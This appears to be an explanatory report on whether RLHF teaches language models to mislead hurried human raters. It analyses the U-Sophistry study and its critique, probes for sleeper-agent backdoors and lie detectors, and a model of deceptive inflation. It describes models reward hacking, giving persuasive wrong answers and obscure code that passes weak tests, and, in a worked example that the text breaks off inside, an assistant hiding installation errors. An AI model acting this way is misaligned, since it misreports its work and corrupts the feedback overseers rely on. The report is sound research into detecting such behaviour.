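# Measuring language models' propensity to mislead time-limited human raters

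## What a timed rating measures and how an answer can mislead it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained further to give useful answers. Part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which relies on the judgments of people called raters. A rater reads an answer, or compares two, and judges its quality, often within a few minutes. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters preferred.

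A rater in a hurry can approve a wrong answer because it looks right. If this happens systematically enough, training on the ratings will reward looking right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this concern, by then some years old, on people and reported that raters accepted wrong answers 18 to 24 percentage points more often after RLHF. How much such a figure reflects the model rather than the raters and the time limit depends on what a rating is and how training uses it.

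### From ratings to a reward

RLHF starts with collecting human judgements. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an openly published collection, raters score two answers on five scales, rank them by strength of preference and justify the ranking in 10 to 50 words. Cox (2026) reported from internal documents, in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, that OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023).

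Even a million judgements will not cover the answers that a model produces during training, so the developer fits a reward model: a second model that predicts the human verdict and can score any number of new answers. It gives each answer a score r, usually on an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal to

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

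The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when one answer leads by one point. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. This penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model's predictions are informative. A small β lets the model move further from the reference copy to raise its score. Developers now also take rewards from AI judges and from automatic checks such as unit tests, but this report is concerned with human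 ratings.

### Correctness, the rating and the proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer actually wants, such as a correct answer. Measuring it requires a more reliable method than a timed rater, such as several people working without a time limit or a full set of tests for a program. That method's verdict on an answer is called the gold label. The human reward is an individual rater's verdict, typically given under time pressure. The proxy reward is the number that training actually increases, normally the reward model's score.

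Raters' mistakes carry over into the reward model and then into the language model trained with it. Hurried raters overlook subtle errors and rely on shortcuts; Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when these are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model learns only from the ratings, so if raters regularly approved answers with an authoritative tone, it gives higher scores to answers with that tone. It also introduces errors of its own because it combines accuracy, tone, safety and whatever else the rater weighed into one number. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. Training then favours the easiest ways to raise the score, and making the tone firmer is easier than improving the proof.

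Only consistent errors have this effect. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for various AI companies who either chose at random or purposely picked the worst answer. Random choices add noise without favouring any style of answer, and sabotage by a few people runs counter to the majority's ratings. A shortcut shared by thousands of careful but rushed raters is more dangerous because the reward model can't distinguish it from a preference.

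Shortcuts may also affect ratings more as models improve. Over successive batches of ratings for *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that raters called negligibly different, or could not decide between, rose sharply. Meta attributed this to both answers having become good. When two answers are that close, presentation is more likely to decide the rating than when one is plainly bad.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy measure without doing what the proxy was meant to track, and much of it is obvious to a person at a glance. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that was rewarded for word overlap with reference summaries and produced barely readable text. Misleading people is harder. The model is trained only against the proxy, so a trick that works on the reward model must also work on people who took no part in the training. It will when the reward model has copied a weakness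 that those people also have.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after RLHF and gets 50 wrong each time.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 |
| Right answers that raters accept | 40 | 42 |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 20 | 32 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% |
| Mistaken verdicts, of all 100 | 30 | 40 |

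The approval rate is the share of all answers, right or wrong, that raters accept as correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Raters accepted 20 of 50 wrong answers before training and 32 of 50 after, so wrong answers accounted for 12 of the 14 additional approvals.

A developer who looked only at approval would see a 14-point improvement but couldn't tell whether the answers had got better. Suppose instead that training had raised the number of right answers to 85, and that raters still accepted 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, as they did at the start. They would have accepted 68 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and approval would again be 74%. A much better model and one that has not improved at all can therefore have the same approval rate, and the developer needs gold labels to tell them apart.

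A rise in the false positive rate can also have more than one cause. In the table, raters accepted slightly more right answers too (84%, up from 80%), so part of the rise could come from a greater willingness to accept any answer, and the rest from a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors, shaped answers and lies

For example, a model might be asked why the captain in a long story turned back. In the story, the reason is low fuel, but the model answers that a storm forced the ship home, and a rater accepts this.

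The wrong answer may be an ordinary error that happens to convince. The model may have predicted a storm because storms turn ships back in many stories, and the sentence is fluent because nearly all the model's sentences are. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds, and found that as the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed wrong answers pass. They attribute such errors to the combination of a plausible text and a reader's shortcuts. The scoring forms changed along with the tasks, so density may not be the whole cause, but the result can be explained without assuming that anything in the model aimed to mislead the reader.

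Alternatively, training may have shaped the presentation. Suppose that during RLHF the model gave some wrong answers alone and others with a quotation from the story, and the reward model scored the second kind higher. Each update then made quotations a little more probable. After many thousands of updates, the model adds a genuine line about dark clouds on the horizon to its storm answer. Calculating these updates from scores and probabilities did not require the model to represent a rater, let alone to want the rater to believe something false.

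A deliberate lie would also require the model to have the information that fuel was the reason and to give the storm answer because a rater would believe it. A rater's acceptance of a wrong answer is poor evidence of a lie, since the answer and the verdict could be the same whether or not the model lied. Comparing the model before and after RLHF can reveal that RLHF shaped its answers, but evidence of a lie would have to include some sign that the right answer was available to the model and that its output depended on the expected effect on the reader.

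Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they studied "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers. They contrast it with misleading behaviour that researchers caused on purpose, through the prompt, the training data or a reward built to be gamed. An effect that no developer intended could in principle be an error, a shaped presentation or a lie.

A model's propensity to mislead is how readily it produces misleading output under given conditions, such as when a user asks an ordinary question. Its capability is how well it could mislead if instructed to. Efficacy is how much the output changes what people believe or decide. Wen and colleagues note that the human tests in an earlier study, by Sharma and colleagues in 2023, used a prompt that told the model to deceive. Such a test gives evidence about capability and efficacy, but not about propensity.

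A false positive rate comes closest to measuring efficacy. If the raters in the invented example had an hour for each answer, the 64% would probably fall, even though the model and its output stayed the same. Drawing a conclusion about the model from such a rate therefore requires first accounting for who the raters were and how much time they had.

### What three minutes allow

In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, raters had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 English words), the question, two possible answers and the model's argument. At a typical adult reading speed of 240 words a minute, the passage alone takes between 15 and 16 minutes. Raters reading at that speed could cover about 720 words in three minutes, or a fifth of the passage, if they read nothing else. The gold labels came from people who answered with no time limit.

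A rater who read a random fifth of the text would have a one-in-five chance of seeing the sentence that decides the question. If the question depended on two sentences far apart, the chance of seeing both would be one in twenty-five. Real raters do better by skimming for names and key words. But they also look at the passages the argument refers to, and confirming that a quoted line is in the text is much quicker than establishing that no other line contradicts it.

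Public evidence on whether such a limit matches commercial deadlines comes mostly from workers and leaked documents. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, described instructions for auditing the answers of Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, with deadlines as short as three minutes. The answers covered subjects such as medication doses and state laws. The guidelines told raters to check for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Google replied that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it had other ways of promoting accuracy. When ratings are used to train a reward model, they influence the language model only indirectly. Google's reply is compatible with that kind of influence but doesn't show that these ratings had any.

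For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. One described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text, and another did fact-checking all day at five minutes a task. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably drew in people with complaints, and some respondents rated search results or moderated videos and never judged a chatbot's answers. The survey therefore shows that limits of about five minutes exist, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

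Better-paid specialists have reported similar pressure. A communications expert said in Bianet's October 2026 article *Humans in the machine* that a client had drastically cut the time for each task and that pay was withheld for work that ran over. Raters at OpenAI's contractors also face some pressure not to work too fast. According to Cox, reviewers there treat very fast work as a possible sign that a rater has secretly used AI.

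Research projects often log how long raters take, which is a different thing from how long they may take. The spread is wide:

- In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judging helpfulness and harmlessness spent a little under a minute per item on average, leaving out long pauses.
- Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair of answers.
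- Ranking two long answers to a deliberately difficult query took 419 seconds in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025).
- For two stories of 450 words each, the median in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) was 5.2 minutes, but one rater's own median was 108 seconds, which implies reading at 500 words a minute with no time left for scoring.

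Three minutes is thus an ordinary amount of time for a rating, but it is short for one that depends on 3,750 words of source text. Most of the tasks above required much less reading.

It is not certain that raters would catch more errors if they had more time. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), raters who spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each segment of a translation marked 4.66 errors per segment, while raters at the annual WMT translation contest spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. But the slower raters were also better qualified and followed a different procedure. A third group, which had nearly the same set-up as the contest but stricter qualification requirements, spent 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34 errors, so much of the gap may come from who the raters were. Raters also sometimes mark errors that aren't real.

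*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting AI-generated suggestions, found almost no correlation between accuracy and total time on the task. In its statistical models, however, more time was associated with both higher accuracy and more corrections. The additional corrections might mean that some people who took longer saw mistakes where there were none. People spend longer on difficult items and get them wrong more often, which can hide a real benefit of extra time. Giving comparable raters the same answers under randomly assigned time limits would separate the effect of time from that of difficulty.

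## The first human study of RLHF and timed raters

Wen and colleagues kept the time limit the same and changed the model. Their raters judged answers from a language model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version produced each answer. The study took 150 hours of human work. It appeared in September 2024 and was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Its two models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters each, which is very small by the standards of late 2026. The results describe those models and are not estimates of rates for current chatbots.

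### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a public collection of questions about long passages. Each question has four possible answers, and Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the wrong one that attracted the most votes. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll put the model's accuracy in one version of the experiment at about 52% before RLHF and 50% after.

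The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic exercises. They have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a chosen input and compare its output with the correct output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Before any RLHF, the researchers taught each model the format of its task. They trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 example answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 programming problems. They then trained these "before" models further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using one of three rewards, to produce the "after" models.

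Two of the rewards were for the reading task. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers with arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a study of AI debate. The judges had no time limit, so the reward model was not learning from rushed mistakes. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers.

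For programming, the researchers had no comparable collection of human verdicts, so they based the reward on how raters tested programs in a pilot study. Those raters used 2.4 unit tests per program on average and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the "before" model passed.

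This rule imitated a rater well. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two human raters and 0.49 between human verdicts and true correctness. But this also makes the programming result less surprising, because the researchers had modelled the reward on their own raters' habits, and a model that has learned to pass two simple tests will probably also pass the simple tests a rater writes. The reading rewards, by contrast, came from judgements that other people had made for other purposes.

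Fluri and colleagues found that the training code had cut most of the passages short, so it is disputed how closely the study resembled ordinary RLHF.

### Raters, pay and questions

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork. Each judged ten practice arguments, and the researchers kept 35 after dismissing those with very low accuracy, especially people who agreed with whatever the model had argued. For programming they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10 after dismissing those who had cheated or been careless. Programming raters had ten minutes per problem. They could run the code and write their own tests, but the interface prevented them from copying the program into ChatGPT.

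Raters gave their confidence that the model was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. On reading questions, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, which came to between $30 and $60 an hour for someone who used all three minutes each time. This gave them a financial reason to find the right answer. Commercial raters usually can't be offered the same incentive, because their employer doesn't know the right answer either.

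No rater saw the same question twice, because a second look might have made the errors easier to find.

Each comparison used 250 questions. On 200 of them, the two versions of the model were either both right or both wrong, in about equal numbers. On the other 50, only one version was right. These proportions differ from those in the full collection, so the researchers reweighted the verdicts before calculating approval and error rates. For example, if the two versions agreed on 60% of all questions, the 200 matched questions would count for 60% of the result, although they make up 80% of the sample.

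They calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both versions had got wrong. Otherwise, if RLHF had corrected the model's obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, raters would have accepted a larger share of the remaining mistakes even if the model had become no more persuasive. Matching the questions rules this out in the reading task, where each question had only one wrong option. Both versions had therefore chosen the same wrong answer, and raters saw it with the same passage and question, so only the argument differed.

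Matching is less effective for the programming task because one wrong program may fail a single obscure test while another fails nearly all of them.

### What changed after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, of all verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
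| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters who made more mistakes | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for the change in raters' mistakes | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Raters approved more answers in all three setups, while correctness hardly moved. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points.

These figures also make it possible to work out which answers gained the extra approvals. Let W be the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, G the share that are right and accepted, and C the share that are right. The approval rate is W + G. The error rate is W + (C − G), because a rater makes a mistake by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. Adding the two gives 2W + C, so

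change in W = ½ × (change in approval + change in errors − change in C).

For the general reward, this is ½ × (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) = 9.3 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points in total, so practically every additional approval went to a wrong answer. The programming result is much the same if correctness stayed level: out of every 100 programs, raters accepted about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. (A one-point change in correctness would alter the figure by half a point.)

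With the task-specific reward, on the same assumption, raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer right ones. Their error rate of 58.5% was also worse than chance. If about half of the answers were right, a rater who tossed a coin or accepted everything would be wrong about 50% of the time. To do worse, raters had to accept wrong answers more often than right ones. A general willingness to approve more answers could not have produced these results, because raters would then have accepted more right answers too.

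### How precise the figures are

There were about 100 questions that both versions got wrong. If one rater judged each answer and all the verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error for the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% would be

1.96 × √(0.410 × 0.590 / 100 + 0.651 × 0.349 / 100) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points. The rise of 24.1 points could then plausibly reflect a true effect anywhere between 11 and 37 points. The margin is also about 13 points for the other two setups, which gives the programming result a range of roughly 5 to 32.

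The verdicts were not independent. Both versions answered the same questions, some of which are hard to check whichever version answers them. This similarity makes a difference between the versions easier to detect, so the true margin of error may be narrower. However, each rater also gave many verdicts. A rater who is lenient with both versions does little harm to the comparison, but some raters may have been much more susceptible to the trained model than others. With only ten programming raters, two or three such people could affect the result considerably.

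Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two versions. They calculated the p-values in the table with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change across raters differs from zero. The two reading results are fairly strong by this test. The programming result only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05, although nine of the ten raters got worse.

The "before" columns also show how noisy the figures are. Both reading setups started from the same model, yet its false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. Each rate covers only the questions that both the original and trained versions got wrong, so the set of questions depends on the trained version. The gap of almost six points is much smaller than the rises after training, but it is large enough that the difference between a rise of 24.1 points with one reading reward and 23.5 with the other is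 not meaningful.

None of these calculations accounts for random variation between training runs. Each setup compared one "before" model with one "after" model, and repeating the training from a different random start might have produced a more or less persuasive "after" model.

### Effort, and training on the truth

In the programming task, the evidence suggests that raters' additional mistakes were not due to a lack of effort. They spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model and 540 on those from the earlier one, and they wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. This is weaker evidence, because a rater who needed four minutes for one argument and eight for another would have run out of time on both.

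As a control, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. The reading model received a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. Raters judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, which is evidence that the training code worked. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Wen and colleagues concluded that flaws in the reward had led the models to exploit human weaknesses.

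For programming, this is a good comparison because the model produced the same kind of output in both cases, while the reward changed from using two easy tests to using all of them. Raters also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

The reading control changed two things. The new reward was accurate, but it also ignored the argument, which the earlier rewards had scored. The model therefore had no reason to write better arguments, and the researchers report that its explanations were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure. So the control is consistent with a less worrying account, in which any reward for convincing arguments makes all arguments more convincing, including those for wrong answers. To separate the two accounts, a researcher would need a reward that accurately scored both arguments and answers, for example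 by having someone check each quotation against the whole passage.

### What counted as being misled

A rater who chose "unsure" counted as having rejected the answer, so a change from doubt to mild confidence looks the same as a change from disbelief to belief. For example, raters might accept 41 of 100 wrong answers, reject 35 and be unsure about 24. If all 24 unsure raters leaned slightly towards the model after training, the false positive rate would rise from 41% to 65%, as it did in the study, although nobody who would have rejected an answer had changed their mind. Readers can't tell from the published rates how much of the real increase came from unsure raters. The distinction matters for measuring what people came to believe, but it may not matter to a developer who trains on yes-or-no verdicts, because a hesitant approval has the same effect as an enthusiastic one.

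Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF, more raters were 100% confident in wrong reading answers, while for wrong programs the increase was mainly in raters who were 75% confident. They suggested that raters knew the programming problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of errors.

The pay scheme makes these ratings difficult to interpret, however. A programming rater earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75% confidence, the amounts were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always paid $2. Suppose a rater thinks that a verdict has a probability p of being correct. The expected payments are:

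- 100% confidence: 9p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 8p
- 75% confidence: 4p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 2p
- unsure: 2

Claiming 100% confidence pays more on average than claiming 75% whenever the rater's chance of being right is above one in six. That chance is never below one half, because a rater can always choose the likelier of the two verdicts. A rater with no idea whether the program works can expect $5 for claiming 100% confidence, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for saying they are unsure. Anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible would therefore report 100% every time.

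Evidently, not everyone did. Some raters may have been honest at their own expense, and others may have preferred a guaranteed $2 to the risk of getting $1, so a change in the ratings could come from a change in belief or in willingness to take risks. In the reading task, pay did not depend on the degree of confidence. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately discouraged "unsure" and advised caution in reading the ratings as probabilities. The payments do not bias the choice between accepting and rejecting, since a correct verdict earned the same either way. But they may have pushed doubtful raters into choosing a side, and a fluent argument could have determined which one.

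Dismissing raters who agreed with everything also affected the results. These raters accept every wrong answer both before and after RLHF, so including them raises both false positive rates and shrinks the difference between them. On the reading task, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, or 24 points. If all ten people dismissed from that task had agreed with everything, keeping them would have made the rise about 54% to 73%, or 19 points. A commercial project with less careful screening might see more wrong answers accepted overall and a smaller increase after RLHF.

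### A detector that worked on a planted backdoor

If raters can't reliably notice misleading answers, one alternative is to look for signs of them inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic (2024) tested probes on models with a planted backdoor. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

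The researchers built a simple probe from two short texts in which a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The reply is "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They recorded the model's activations for both texts and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. The probe scored a new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. It reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that it scored a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't 99.3% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

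Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own RLHF-trained model. They replaced the subtraction with a small neural network, searched through many settings and reported the best score, which was little better than guessing.

We would expect the probe to fail if the wrong answers were ordinary errors or the result of shaped presentation, so its failure doesn't show that the model was hiding its lies especially well. Anthropic's probe had an easier job because it read only the prompt and predicted whether a switch was on, without having to judge whether code was faulty. The switch was also unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and Anthropic warned that the signal might be a by-product of how the researchers had planted the backdoor. A probe for wrong programs can work only if the model contains some sign that a program is wrong, and a seven-billion-parameter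 model that makes an honest mistake may contain none.

Later studies have found that a detector's success on instructed lies is a poor guide to its success on uninstructed ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared deceptive and truthful answers to the same prompt. Their detector scored the deceptive answer higher in 90% to 100% of pairs when an instruction had caused the deception, but in 53% to 72% when there had been no such instruction. At the threshold they used in practice, it flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from an eight-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a larger one. Many of these lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so the choice of examples may explain part of the gap. *Did you lie?* (2026) likewise found that detectors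 could do substantially worse on models that had learned to lie through training than on models prompted to lie.

Some results are more encouraging. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained probes on instructed deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, and they reached an AUROC of about 92% on uninstructed deception. Probes trained on uninstructed deception reached 98% and carried over almost perfectly to instructed lies, which suggests collecting uninstructed examples where possible. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation and reported that they caught deception the model had not put into words.

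But Luikham and Hollinsworth's group gave the model the relevant fact in its prompt, and the labels in *Telling FIBS* mark falsehoods that contradict information the model has. The model in Wen's study may have had no such information about the answers that misled raters. A detector could therefore pass all of these tests and still miss a wrong answer when the model has no sign that it is wrong and RLHF has made the supporting argument more convincing. To find out whether a detector catches such answers, researchers would have to test it on them, with gold labels and a record of which answers the raters accepted.

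## Whether ordinary training produced the result

Raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. Critics have not disputed that measurement, only what kind of training produced it. Wen and colleagues described their training as a "standard RLHF pipeline". Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, who had planned to build on the study, read its code and found faults that they believed made the training unrealistic and favoured misleading arguments. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

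### What the model and the reward model could see

The human raters had the whole passage, but the reward model scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could not check the argument against the story. The language model received the passage during RLHF, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length.

Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each full passage and its shortened version, and asked whether the shortened version was still enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions had become unanswerable. With the full passages, it correctly answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions, which suggests that it could interpret the stories well enough to judge.

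To see why this matters, consider what a model gains during training by trying to be right instead of guessing. The gain in reward is roughly

(rise in the chance of choosing the right answer) × (extra score for a right answer).

The first factor is small because the passages were shortened. A model that correctly answers every answerable training question and guesses on the rest would be right 0.114 × 100% + 0.886 × 50% ≈ 56% of the time, only six points better than guessing on every question. The second factor is small because the reward model doesn't see the passage, so it can't determine which option the story supports unless the wording reveals it. The product is therefore close to zero. A more convincing argument still raises the score, and an invented quotation isn't penalized because the reward model has no text to check it against.

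The trained models hardly seemed to choose between answers. When Fluri and colleagues reran the original code, each model settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it for about 98% of questions. The published "before" model already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that picks B regardless of the story and then argues for B is not concealing a right answer it has worked out, so its arguments look more like the shaped presentation described earlier than like lies.

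The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. A correct program that needs more tokens is cut off, fails its tests and earns no reward, while a dense program that passes the two simple tests earns the full reward. This favours compact code, which is harder for a rater to read. Even so, Fluri and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

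They also complained that the original paper never mentions these limits. That is nearly true. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without a passage, but most readers would have taken this as shorthand, because the table also lists no passage for the language model, which did receive part of one.

### The rerun

Fluri and colleagues then repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can take in 128,000. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and had the language model reason before answering. In the original setup, the model answered first and argued for its answer afterwards.

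Accuracy rose to about 70%, but the critique gives two starting points. A footnote reports a rise from 49% to 72%, and the appendix to the forum version reports a rise from 36% to 70%. The 36% is well below chance, so it can't reflect reading ability alone. Early in training, many responses ran out of space before reaching an answer, which could explain the lower figure if they were counted as wrong. In that case, 49% is the better baseline, and the improvement is about 23 points.

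In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened passages and the reward model without a story.

| Model and prompt | Passages | Accuracy | Reward hacking, as the critics defined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | Cut or missing | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Cut or missing | Near chance | No |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Full | 49% → 72% | No |
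| Llama 2, answer first | Full | Not run | Not run |

The last two Llama 3.1 runs show that full passages made a large difference to accuracy, but not that the missing text caused the reward hacking. Fluri and colleagues wrote that the hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information, but it did not return in their second run, where the information was also missing. Something about Llama 2 or the original prompts must have contributed, and they did not test the two factors separately. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which was near the limit of their budget. They argued that the original result is fragile in either case, since it disappears with a newer model or with modest changes to the prompts.

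Their definition of reward hacking also makes its disappearance hard to interpret. The definition requires the reward model's score to rise while accuracy falls. But accuracy in the original setup started near chance and fell by about two points, which is less than the random error expected from a few hundred questions. A model whose accuracy stayed flat while its arguments became more convincing would not count as hacking, although it could mislead raters just as the original model did.

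No human raters judged the rerun's answers. Fluri and colleagues reasoned that a model must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so they took the absence of hacking as evidence that the model wasn't exploiting people either. However, the repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody knows how convincing those were. Suppose raters accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% after, as in the original study. Out of 100 answers, they would accept 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and 20 of the 28 wrong ones after, so fewer errors would get past them in total even though each had become harder to catch.

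### The reply and the control

In the forum version of the critique, Wen's group replied that they had built flaws into the reward models on purpose, to study what happens when supervision is flawed. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, using a reward that can be gamed does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, because ordinary preference models can be gamed too. They also argued that the behaviour that emerged differed substantially from the flaws they had built in. For example, they had given the programming reward too few tests, and the model had produced obscure programs that passed tests written by people.

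They defended the setup's realism by saying that withholding the passage from the reward model simulated a real weakness, since a person with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. Earlier studies of AI debate had also given judges less information than the debaters. They added that cutting inputs is common in popular training software. Leading laboratories can probably afford long inputs, they said, but many other companies may not be able to. They called intentionality "a spectrum" and stood by their claim, but accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

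The reply is persuasive on intent, since nobody has pointed to a reward for deceiving people and developers do train on flawed judgements. It is less persuasive on realism, because a rater with three minutes can still check a quotation against the passage, but a reward model that isn't given the passage can't. The debate judges whose verdicts were used to train the task-specific reward model also had help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

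The study's own raters show how much information was lost. Before RLHF, they made mistakes on 40.8% of answers in the general-reward setup. If half of the answers were right, the gap between the share of right answers they accepted and the share of wrong ones was

1 − 2 × 0.408 ≈ 18 percentage points.

A reward that accurately matched these hurried raters' judgments would therefore have given the model some credit for being right. And the raters' lack of time is no reason to shorten the passage that the model reads.

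Correctness improved in the control where Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, but for the reading task this doesn't rule out the missing text as a cause. A model given the shortened passages could still gain several points by answering the few answerable questions and picking up hints in the options. The critics would also expect a reward for being right to produce fewer misleading arguments, so the control is compatible with both their account and that of Wen and colleagues.

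The programming control is more informative. The false positive rate rose much less when the reward came from all the tests than when it came from two simple ones. Assuming the same length limits applied in both cases, they can't alone have caused the original rise. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading results, although the programming result is based on only ten raters and a reward that the researchers wrote themselves. The reading results are best taken as evidence about RLHF with a reward model that can't consult the source.

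### When raters see only part of the situation

A reward model without access to the story is an extreme case of a more general problem, in which raters see only part of what an AI system did and form a belief about the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF mathematically under this condition.

They compared the true value of the system's behaviour with its apparent value, meaning what the rater expects it to be worth given what they can see. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. They then defined two failures relative to a reference system:

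- **Deceptive inflation:** average overestimation is higher, and so is the average apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** average underestimation is lower, but so is the average true value. The system gives up real value to make its good work visible.

Suppose an AI assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log. The installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because the user doesn't know to fix it. The assistant can also skip the installation, which is worth 0 and leaves the log blank, just as a hidden failure does. A rater who sees a blank log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the installation, so the rater values a blank log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

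| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

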